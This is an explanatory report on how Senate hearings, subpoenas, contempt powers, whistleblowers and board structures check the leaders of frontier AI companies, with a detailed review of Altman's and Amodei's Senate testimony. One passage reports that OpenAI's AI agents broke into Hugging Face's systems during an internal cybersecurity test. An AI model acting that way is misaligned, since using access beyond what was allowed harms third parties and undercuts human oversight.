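# Senate hearings and whistleblowers as checks on AI company leadership

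## What are these checks, and why are they aimed at the people who run AI companies?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) are called frontier AI companies because they train some of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their chief executives decide how fast to build the models, how to test them and when to release them, and Congress has passed no general law governing those decisions. Outside scrutiny comes mainly from legislators who question the executives, insiders who disclose what they have seen, and regulators who open inquiries.

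Legislators' most visible tool is the hearing, a usually public meeting where a committee questions witnesses, often under oath. On 8 May 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, noted that Altman had openly embraced calls for regulation at a hearing two years earlier. Committees also have less visible tools. They can send a letter of inquiry, which asks for answers or documents but does not by itself compel a response. They can also hold a transcribed interview, in which legislators or their staff question a witness behind closed doors and keep a word-for-word record. If someone refuses either request, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Defying a congressional subpoena is contempt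 of Congress, which can lead to prosecution or a court order.

Disclosure by insiders depends on a whistleblower, a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 with a post on X that called for a pause in development. The term "whistleblower" applies whether or not the report is correct or legally protected. A protected disclosure is a report whose content, recipient and author meet the conditions of a law that forbids punishing it. Retaliation is any punishment for a disclosure, such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit. A company can also discourage criticism in advance with a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids a person to criticise it.

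The most important U.S. regulator in this area is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. It can send companies a 6(b) order, which requires them to provide information for a study, without alleging that anyone broke the law. In September 2025 it sent these orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. When the FTC suspects a violation of civil law, it can compel documents or answers through a civil investigative demand.

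### Why the leaders themselves

The chief executives have invited some of this attention by warning about their own products, which raises questions about what they are doing to prevent harm. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) recalls that Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and that Musk spoke in 2023 of "civilization destruction".

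The rules now in place also depend on AI executives keeping their word. In September 2026 Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The White House called the pledge "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that a company could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that technology billionaires cannot reliably police themselves, so Congress must legislate. She has a political interest in the argument, since her party takes control of Congress in January 2027. Trump, by contrast, encourages what he calls self-policing and resists anything that might slow an industry he regards as critical to global competition.

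Committees also want a company's leader to testify for a practical reason, which is that a policy director can explain the company's position on an issue such as liability but cannot change it during the hearing. When the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk on 5 October 2026, Anthropic sent the head of its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own’* (2026) describes the Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, as frustrated at times by the lack of direct answers, including on who is liable when a model causes serious financial harm or death.

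### Who can dismiss the chief executive

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. This check works unevenly at the frontier AI companies, and barely at one of them.

Musk runs SpaceXAI through SpaceX. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, he would hold about 82.4% of the votes once the offering closed. Public investors buy Class A shares with one vote each, while insiders hold Class B shares with ten. Only the Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and he owns roughly 91.6% of Class B, so only he can remove himself, as Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) pointed out. Shareholders must together hold 3% of the stock, about $53 billion at the offering price, to sue the directors on the company's behalf or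 to put most kinds of proposal to a vote. Three public pension officials, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, in their *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO*, called the reported structure more restrictive than those of Meta or Alphabet.

Meta's board has the formal power to dismiss Mark Zuckerberg. In its annual proxy statement, which goes to shareholders before they vote, Meta (2026) said its executives serve at the board's discretion. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and the directors stand for election every year, so he could replace a board that opposed him. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of an investors' network, puts his share of the votes above 61%. Meta's board opposed a proposal on the share structure again in 2026, arguing that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term.

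Google belongs to Alphabet, whose board can dismiss Sundar Pichai. Pichai has no controlling stake, but the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes between them through the same kind of ten-vote shares. Founders say such shares let them plan for the long term, while critics say they make insiders less accountable (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI tried to give final authority to people without a financial stake. Anthropic's board can dismiss Amodei. Under the arrangement the company published in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, gradually gains the power to choose a majority of the directors. However, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can alter the trust without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's directors can dismiss Altman, and a nonprofit, known since October 2025 as the OpenAI Foundation, appoints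 those directors and can remove them. When that arrangement began, mostly the same people sat on the boards of the nonprofit and the company, which limits how well the nonprofit can oversee the company.

### November 2023: a board dismisses Altman and loses

An earlier board of OpenAI's nonprofit tested its power of dismissal on Friday 17 November 2023, when it removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board's formal position was strong because the nonprofit controlled the company and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had no seat on the board.

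The decision lasted less than a week. By Monday Microsoft had offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. Many of them had money at stake, because a pending sale of employee shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had voted to dismiss Altman but signed the letter too. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever left the board, as did Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted to remove Altman.

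People still disagree about what went wrong. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about product safety, and concluded that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal. They also faulted the old directors for acting in haste, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. In May, Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that self-governance cannot reliably withstand profit incentives. These explanations are compatible. A better-prepared board might have persuaded more of the staff, but its legal right to dismiss Altman would still not have stopped employees and an investor from taking most of the company's value elsewhere.

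### What only the company knows

Toner's board complained of a lack of candour, and outsiders see even less of the company than its directors do. Researchers can test a model once it is public, but until then only the company and whoever it lets in know what the model did in testing. Some of the most serious incidents have happened before release. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share code and models. Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) quotes a letter to Altman in which Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, complained that OpenAI "redacted many important details".

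Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models, told a hearing of Hawley's subcommittee that companies and the government should tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and which incidents have occurred. He also said that agents now act so fast and in such volume that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A subpoena can obtain what a company has recorded, but not an understanding that the company lacks. At the New York hearing, Menin concluded that none of the four companies present could quantify the risk of a catastrophe.

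A chief executive can also prevent the board from weighing a conflict of interest by not disclosing it. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips on which much of the industry trains its models. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he had not disclosed to his board an affair with a businesswoman, Alice Huang, according to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*. According to NPR's *WATCH LIVE* (2026), US officials say that she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, and the authorities are investigating her company, an Nvidia customer, over chip smuggling. Jensen Huang said that he had found no proof that the company smuggled Nvidia's chips.

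### How one check sets off the next

These kinds of scrutiny can complement each other. An insider can't compel a company to answer questions but can tell a committee, which has that power, what to ask for. In the full sequence, an insider tells a reporter or a committee about a problem, and a legislator writes to the company. If the reply lacks detail, the committee calls a hearing. Testimony may give an agency grounds for an inquiry or a senator material for a bill. The company may change its behaviour at any point, either because it is forced to or to avoid being forced.

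Real cases tend to cover only part of that distance. In the autumn of 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, replied that it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand transparency, according to *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* in Common Dreams, an openly progressive outlet. By 31 October twenty House Democrats had written to Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models in place until independent oversight exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The signatories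 belonged to the minority party, and Altman was free to ignore them. Casar's label was also a guess, because OpenAI had not said what the three shared or with whom.

The Hugging Face case went further, and began with an incident rather than an insider's report. On 9 September 2026, Hawley sent Altman 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October for answers and documents. At his subcommittee's hearing on 30 September, the day before the deadline, Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers. The senators ended the hearing without agreeing on what to do next.

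### What counts as an effect

Scrutiny can change things in four ways, and they differ a good deal in weight.

New information means a fact that the public, a legislator or a regulator did not have before, such as Huang's admission about his board. It does not include opinions restated under oath.

Changed conduct means that the company does something differently. Meta, for example, is still subject to an FTC consent order, a binding settlement with the agency. Members of the board's audit and privacy committee must meet the order's independence requirements, and the committee oversees the choice of an outside assessor who reviews Meta's privacy practices every two years. A promise at a hearing is weaker evidence of changed conduct, as Altman's two appearances suggest.

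Changed personnel means that someone, not necessarily the leader, loses, leaves or gains a post. The three researchers at OpenAI lost their jobs while Altman kept his, so such a change can be a harmful consequence of disclosure instead of a success.

New law means a statute or binding rule in force. Hawley's liability standard would count only if Congress enacted it.

Any of these changes can follow scrutiny without resulting from it. To tell the difference, it helps to ask whether the change came after the scrutiny, whether the company gave the scrutiny as a reason, and whether another explanation would account for the change just as well.

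Anthropic, OpenAI and Google probably agreed to appear at the New York hearing because the council threatened to subpoena them. Menin, the council's Speaker, said they agreed only after the threat, and no other motive for their change of mind stands out. But she had reason to stress her own leverage, and the threat had limits, since SpaceXAI stayed away even after the city issued a subpoena.

Later in September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, a much larger change whose cause is less clear. The pause came after Hawley's letter, but when the Associated Press asked what AI companies stood to gain from their warnings, OpenAI's spokesperson cited the pause as the company's own initiative, saying that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". The AP also pointed to the midterm elections and to the stock-market listings OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for,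 both of which made a cautious image valuable. OpenAI's run of security incidents gave it another reason to pause. This evidence doesn't establish that the Senate caused the pause, though the letter may have added to the pressure.

The test can't detect deterrence. If an executive drops a risky plan because he imagines having to defend it before a committee, there is no letter, hearing or announcement to put in order. Deterrence may be the most valuable effect of these checks, though it is also the hardest to demonstrate.

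## What can the Senate make an executive do?

The prospect of a hearing deters an executive only if refusing to appear has consequences. An executive who turns down an invitation or ignores a letter risks little beyond bad publicity. A committee can issue a subpoena but can't punish anyone for defying it.

The Constitution does not mention a congressional power to investigate, but the Supreme Court inferred one in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), reasoning that legislators need facts to write laws and that "mere requests for such information often are unavailing" (Garvey 2017, *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas*). An inquiry must therefore serve a legislative purpose. Questions about how companies test AI models would easily meet that standard while Congress is considering AI bills. In 1929 the Court rejected the argument that a witness may stay silent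 because related lawsuits are pending, so a company could not refuse to answer merely because someone was suing it over the same events.

### Requests that an executive can refuse

The chair of the committee or subcommittee decides whom to invite to testify, without a vote, and the process can take little more than a week. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Rules of Procedure* require seven days' public notice of a hearing, but the chair can shorten this with the consent of the ranking member, who leads the committee's minority-party members. A single senator can take sworn testimony.

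The minority party can request a witness but cannot add one to the list. Before the Banking Committee's December 2026 hearing on Nvidia, Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify under oath as well. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), a tracker of lawmakers' plans, reports that Lutnick did not stay on the witness list.

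Any senator, including one in the minority, can send a letter of inquiry and set any deadline. In 2025 Blumenthal wrote to technology companies that had donated to President Trump's new White House ballroom. On 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, he demanded records again and warned of possible subpoenas in January. The Straits Times' *US senator probes tech ballroom donors and FCC chief over records* reports that over the previous two years major companies had ignored such investigations or provided no documents.

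A transcribed interview takes longer to arrange because the committee and the witness's lawyers must agree on terms. Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that lawyers need to know the rules for depositions (compulsory private interviews) when they negotiate, even though those rules do not formally apply to transcribed interviews. In the House, the deposition rules give each political party up to an hour per round, which allows far more follow-up than a public hearing. The public cannot watch the interview, however. When House committees arranged to interview Huang this way in December 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the interview should not replace a public hearing.

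After a hearing, senators can also submit written questions for the record. This gives the company time to check its facts and lets its lawyers draft answers that reveal little. If the committee finds the answers evasive, it must ask again or issue a subpoena.

### Who can issue a subpoena

The Senate's standing rules let every committee and subcommittee subpoena witnesses and documents, under procedures each committee sets. Most committees require the chair to get agreement from either the ranking member or a majority of the committee. *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas*, by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, sets out the rules in force until January 2027. Five of the committees are likely to matter to AI companies.

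| Committee | What the chair needs |
|---|---|
| Judiciary | The ranking member's agreement, or a committee vote |
| Banking | The ranking member's agreement, or a majority vote |
| Commerce | The ranking member's approval, or no objection within 72 hours; after an objection, a committee vote |
| Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | A majority vote to authorise the investigation; a further vote can delegate subpoenas to the chair |
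| Homeland Security | Written notice to the ranking member and a 72-hour wait, which the chair can skip by certifying urgency |

The 72 hours exclude weekends. Homeland Security's rule gives its chair the most latitude. The committee decided in 2025 to let its chair act alone, which Bloomberg Law described as a major expansion of investigative power. Ted Cruz, who chairs Commerce, sought the same authority that year, but Commerce's rules still give the ranking member a chance to object.

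When a committee has to vote, the minority can delay the vote. On the Judiciary Committee, the chair must give three days' notice of a meeting, and any member can then have an item held over for at least a week. The committee needs nine members present to do business, including two from the minority. If a member objects to ending debate, ending it takes twelve votes, including one from the minority.

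In November 2023 the Democratic majority on the Senate Judiciary Committee wanted to subpoena Harlan Crow and Leonard Leo, two conservatives who had arranged luxury travel and other benefits for Supreme Court justices. Republicans invoked a Senate rule limiting how long committees can meet while the Senate is in session, which left the chair, Dick Durbin, only minutes to hold the vote. Roll Call's *Senate Democrats authorize subpoenas related to Supreme Court ethics probe* (2023) describes Durbin calling the roll over the objections of Lindsey Graham, the ranking member, after the other Republicans had left the room. All 11 Democrats voted in favour. Crow's office then claimed the vote had broken the committee's rules, which gave Crow an argument for resisting the subpoena.

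### What happens if the witness ignores it

A Senate committee cannot make an executive appear merely by issuing a subpoena, just as the New York City Council could not make SpaceXAI appear. The committee can vote to recommend that the full Senate hold the witness in contempt or sue him, but it cannot jail or fine him itself. Senators who oppose enforcement can filibuster, so a contested case needs 60 votes. *Senate Democrats authorize subpoenas in the Supreme Court ethics probe* (Groves and Sherman, 2023) judged that the subpoenas for Crow and Leo would probably go unenforced for that reason.

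If the Senate does act, it has three routes.

**Criminal referral.** Under 2 U.S.C. 192, anyone Congress has summoned commits a misdemeanour by wilfully failing to appear, withholding documents or refusing to answer a pertinent question. The penalty is one to twelve months in jail and a fine of up to $100,000. Prosecutors must prove that the refusal was deliberate, but not that it was in bad faith. Under section 194, the Senate's presiding officer certifies the facts to a US attorney, whose "duty" is to bring them before a grand jury.

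The Justice Department doesn't accept that this duty binds it. The Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Contempt of Congress* (2023) reports that the House held ten people in criminal contempt between 2008 and mid-2023, and that the department sought to indict only two of them. That record probably understates the risk to an AI executive, because most of the refusals to prosecute involved claims of executive privilege, the president's right to keep some government communications confidential. A company cannot claim that privilege for its own affairs. One of the two people indicted was Stephen Bannon, a former presidential adviser, who received a four-month jail sentence. But a conviction does not force the witness to testify, and testifying late generally does not cancel the offence.

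**Civil enforcement.** If the Senate wants the information more than it wants to punish the witness, it can direct its lawyers to sue in the federal district court in Washington under 28 U.S.C. 1365. A judge first decides whether the subpoena is valid. If the judge orders the witness to comply and he refuses, the judge can hold him in contempt of court and fine or jail him until he does. Garvey found only six cases between 1979 and 2017 in which the Senate had authorised such a suit.

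The latest of them involved a technology executive, Carl Ferrer, who ran the classified-advertising website Backpage.com and resisted a subpoena for documents about its advertisements for commercial sex. The Senate authorised a suit on 17 March 2016. Almost five months later, on 5 August, the court rejected his argument that the subpoena violated the First Amendment and granted the Senate's application.

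Under its **inherent contempt** power, the Senate can also order its own officers to arrest a witness, try him before the chamber and hold him until he complies or the session ends. This requires no prosecutor or prior court order, and Congress relied on it heavily until 1934. It fell out of use partly because trials took up the whole chamber's time. Garvey suggests that a committee could now hear the evidence instead, since the Supreme Court declined in 1993 to stop the Senate from having a committee hear impeachment evidence. A majority of senators would still have to be willing to detain a chief executive on the Senate's own authority.

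### Lying, forgetting and staying silent

An executive who does testify faces two main criminal laws against lying. Perjury, under 18 U.S.C. 1621, requires an oath. Prosecutors must prove that the witness made a false statement without believing it, and that the statement was material, meaning capable of influencing the inquiry. The false-statements law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, requires no oath. It covers material falsehoods told knowingly and wilfully in an investigation or review under a committee's authority, so lying in an unsworn interview or a written answer can lead to charges. Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying in a written statement to two congressional committees. The law applies less clearly to answers a company gives an individual senator outside any committee inquiry. Each offence ordinarily carries up to five years in prison.

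Neither law requires a witness to be forthcoming. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads, because the questioner is responsible for following up. Senators often have only about five minutes each to ask questions at a hearing, so a practised witness can let the time run out.

The answer "I do not recall" is harder still to prosecute. A document may prove that an executive attended a meeting three years ago, but prosecutors must prove that he remembered it when he testified. They would need something like a message he sent the week he testified that discussed the meeting. A chief executive who attends dozens of meetings a week can plausibly say that he forgot one.

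Charges of lying to Congress are rare, and some defendants have pleaded to lesser charges. In the 1970s Richard Helms, a former director of the CIA, and Richard Kleindienst, a former attorney general, pleaded to misdemeanour contempt instead of standing trial for perjury. Scott Bloch, a former head of a federal agency, pleaded guilty to contempt after prosecutors charged him in 2010 (Congressional Research Service, 2021). None of the three was a company executive. The Justice Department also decides whether to bring these cases, so a committee that believes an executive lied can only refer the matter to the department.

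The Fifth Amendment lets a witness refuse to give answers that could help convict him of a crime, but not answers that would only embarrass him. A corporation has no such right, so a company generally has to hand over its records even if its chief executive stays silent. A committee can overcome a witness's refusal by a two-thirds vote to seek immunity, followed by a court order. Prosecutors then cannot use the testimony against him, except in a case about lying or disobeying the order, so committees are wary of granting immunity to someone who may have committed a crime.

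Trade secrets give an executive much less protection. Congress can obtain confidential material, and no general privilege lets a company withhold a document because it would be useful to competitors. Model weights, the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves, would be an extreme case, and a company would have good reason to argue that a committee neither needs them nor can store them safely. In practice, the two sides negotiate over redactions, closed sessions or inspection without copies. A chair's promise to limit access may not be enough, because the health committee's rules give any of its members who asks access to what an investigation obtains, subject to the Senate's own restrictions.

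### If a chief executive declines an invitation

Suppose a Judiciary subcommittee invites the head of an AI company to a hearing, and he offers to send a policy director instead. The subcommittee's chair can't subpoena him, because Judiciary's rules reserve that power for the chair of the full committee. If the full committee's chair has other priorities or doesn't want a fight with the company, the executive doesn't have to appear.

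If the chair and ranking member agree to a subpoena, it can go out the same day. If the ranking member refuses, the committee has to vote, and the notice period and a postponement can take a week or two. The vote can fail if a member of the majority defects, and it can be challenged if the minority walks out.

Most executives would negotiate at this stage, but Ralph de la Torre, chief executive of the bankrupt hospital company Steward Health Care, did not reach an agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Contempt Actions in the 118th Congress* (2025) gives the dates. The Senate health committee subpoenaed him on 25 July 2024. His lawyer asked for a postponement, but the chair and ranking member jointly overruled the objections, and he failed to appear. On 19 September the committee approved a criminal referral and a civil suit, and the Senate then voted unanimously to hold him in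 contempt. On 30 September he sued the committee, claiming the subpoena violated his right against self-incrimination. He left his post the next day.

That took about two months, with both parties united against an unpopular witness. If only one party wanted to act, the case would probably fail on the Senate floor for lack of 60 votes. Even if the Senate approved a criminal referral, the Justice Department could decline to prosecute. A civil suit as quick as the one against Backpage would take almost five more months. A committee that subpoenaed a chief executive in January might therefore not have a court order until August, and the executive could then appear and invoke the Fifth Amendment.

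The choice of committee can remove some of these obstacles. The Homeland Security Committee lets its subcommittees write their own subpoena rules. Rules published in 2019 on GovInfo, the government's online archive, let the chair of its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations issue a subpoena after only notifying the ranking member. If that rule is still in force, the subcommittee's chair could bypass both the full committee's chair and the vote, but not the later steps.

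### What changes in January 2027

Democrats take control of the Senate on 3 January 2027. The majority party chooses the committee chairs, who decide what to investigate, whom to invite and when to seek a subpoena. It also controls the Senate's schedule, so it decides whether a contempt resolution reaches the floor. Blumenthal is due to chair the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Sheldon Whitehouse is due to chair Judiciary, according to National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress*, which lists AI safety and cybersecurity among the likely subjects of Democratic inquiries. The Associated Press reported in December that senators had not decided whether to create a separate committee for AI.

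The new majority can also change the subpoena rules, because committees adopt new rules in each Congress. Democrats could copy the rule Republicans adopted on the Homeland Security Committee in 2025 and let other chairs issue subpoenas alone. If they leave the Judiciary Committee's rules as they are, Republicans will be able to delay votes there much as they did in 2023.

Enforcement will change less. Democrats will still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and until January 2029 the Justice Department will answer to Trump, who resists restrictions on the industry. A civil suit avoids the department, so it looks like the more promising route against an AI company if enough Republicans support it. The law lets such a suit continue after the Congress that began it ends, if the Senate or the committee certifies that it still wants the evidence.

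Most executives may never test these powers. A listed company, or one preparing to list, has reasons to avoid a public contempt vote even if it expects to win in court. Senator Ed Markey has said that technology executives should "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing", according to Arab News' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump*. The companies that gave Blumenthal nothing in 2025 now have to decide whether to answer him before he can compel them to.

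## What have AI chief executives told the Senate, and did it hold?

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei testified in 2023 by invitation, so no committee had to test whether it could compel them. They described their companies and advised Congress on what to do about AI. A false statement about a company can be a crime, but an executive can abandon advice without breaking any law. Altman has since abandoned the most important advice he gave.

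### Altman asks for a licensing agency

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, also testified. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, swore in all three.

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which rules they would write if they were in charge. According to a transcript of the hearing, Altman wanted a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by independent experts. Altman was asking for more regulation than IBM's Montgomery, who opposed a new agency.

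Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 did not need licences. He had in mind systems approaching artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and he said these might take a long time to arrive. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where to set the threshold, Altman said that the computing power used to build a model would be the easiest measure, but that he preferred one based on what the model could do. Pressed for examples, he suggested a model that can manipulate people's beliefs or one that can help create novel biological agents.

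OpenAI later wrote its own thresholds in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, listed persuasion among the dangers the company would track. In April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion off that list and left it to other policies, such as its rules for users. In July 2025 it began, as a precaution, to treat ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology. That comes close to Altman's second example, though OpenAI's definition covers help with known biological threats and he had spoken of novel ones. By then Altman no longer wanted a licensing agency.

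Altman also told the senators that OpenAI extensively tests the safety of any new system and brings in outside experts before releasing it, and that it had spent more than six months testing GPT-4.

Sworn evidence that complicates this account emerged in May 2026 at the trial of *Musk v. OpenAI*, in which Elon Musk accused Altman of betraying the company's charitable mission. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Her evidence suggests that OpenAI's safeguards depended more on Altman's word than the senators could have known. It doesn't prove that his Senate testimony was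 false, because a model could skip the board and still go through the tests he described.

Altman replied in general terms to testimony depicting him as dishonest. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he disagreed with it and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

At the 2023 hearing, Kennedy also asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman said that his pay covered health insurance and that "I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. Altman said much the same a month later, explaining that he already had "enough money", according to Robison (2023) in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*.

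On 12 May 2026, Altman confirmed under oath at the Musk trial that he holds an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. He holds it as a limited partner, a passive investor, in a Y Combinator fund. He still says he has no direct stake, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, accused Altman of failing to disclose this to the Senate. A TechCrunch article reposted on poweredbyai.app reports the exchange. Altman conceded that he hadn't mentioned the fund, but said it is "well understood" what being a passive owner of many venture funds means. Molo asked whether Altman had thought Kennedy was "a very sophisticated investor".

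The two men disagreed about what "equity" means. If it means shares Altman himself owned, his answer was true, and the Supreme Court's *Bronston* decision protects a literally true answer even when it misleads. But Kennedy had asked about money, and a listener could reasonably conclude that Altman would gain nothing if OpenAI grew more valuable. The TechCrunch article calls the statement technically true, while Tech Brew wrote that Altman now appears to have had an equity stake after all. Altman's lawyers responded to the cross-examination with a brief accusing Molo of making "unsubstantiated allegations". The omission was also less misleading if the stake was small, since a tiny share of a large fund would hardly influence anyone's advice to Congress.

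Altman's holdings in other companies create a larger conflict of interest. A document shown at the trial listed his stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Those stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. The largest was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*, Altman testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion. That was several months before he told Kennedy he was doing the job because he loved it.

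Altman said he had recused himself "on both sides" of a 2024 agreement between the two companies and had not signed it. Molo also saw an "obvious conflict" in Altman's role in negotiating a content deal with Reddit while he held Reddit shares. Altman replied that OpenAI's board was to approve the final terms and that other people had been in the room. He also testified that he had never received money from OpenAI's startup fund and had controlled it only temporarily, according to Lopatto (2026).

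None of this contradicts his Senate testimony, because Kennedy did not ask about other companies and both deals came a year later. But a senator learns little from a single question about pay. Kennedy took the answer as a joke and ended his turn. Three years later, a lawyer with documents and time for follow-up questions found out far more.

### Amodei's warning and Schumer's closed forums

Amodei testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023, with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. His main subject was biological weapons. He said Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that existing models could supply, incompletely and unreliably, some of the specialist knowledge needed to make such weapons. He saw a substantial risk that models would fill the remaining gaps within two to three years and let many more people carry out large-scale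 attacks.

Amodei's forecast has partly held up. In May 2025, 22 months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training make such a weapon. Anthropic had not shown that the model could give this help, and it was judging its own product against a threshold it had written. The decision is therefore weak evidence that Amodei was right about the threat, though it is better evidence that he meant the warning.

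Amodei made three recommendations to the subcommittee: secure the supply of advanced chips, require new models to pass safety tests before release, and fund research into better tests. Anthropic later retreated from the second. In July 2024 it asked California legislators to amend a bill, SB 1047, so that the state could not penalise developers for their safety practices before any harm had occurred. It argued that the science of safety was too young for fixed rules. Amodei had also told the Senate that testing was in its infancy, but he had concluded that the government should fund it and then make it compulsory. After California weakened the bill, he wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In June 2025 Amodei proposed a federal law that would require companies to publish how they test their models, which is less demanding than requiring the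 models to pass a test.

Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, moved much of the Senate's discussion with executives into nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums". Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang attended the first, on 13 September, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and more than 60 senators. Schumer asked the guests whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and said afterward that they all raised their hands.

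Executives who raised their hands at Schumer's forums committed themselves to very little. The forums were not hearings, so nobody testified under oath, and senators in the audience could not question the guests directly. Schumer's office published participants' written statements but no transcript. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, both objected to letting technology billionaires advise senators in private. Schumer argued that executives would speak more candidly without cameras, and that senators needed to understand the technology before writing laws about it. In May 2024 he and three other senators published a policy roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in government spending on AI research outside defence and left the committees to write any rules.

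### From licences to voluntary testing

Altman next testified in Congress on 8 May 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee. Republicans now controlled the Senate, and the hearing was about beating China. He appeared with executives from Microsoft and the chip designer AMD, and the head of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Lima-Strong writes that all four urged a hands-off approach.

In 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could put an AI developer out of business. He later called mandatory vetting "disastrous", and he also saw no need for a milder idea, that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should set standards for AI. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, quotes a summary of his answer, in which he said "I don't think we need it" but added that it could be helpful.

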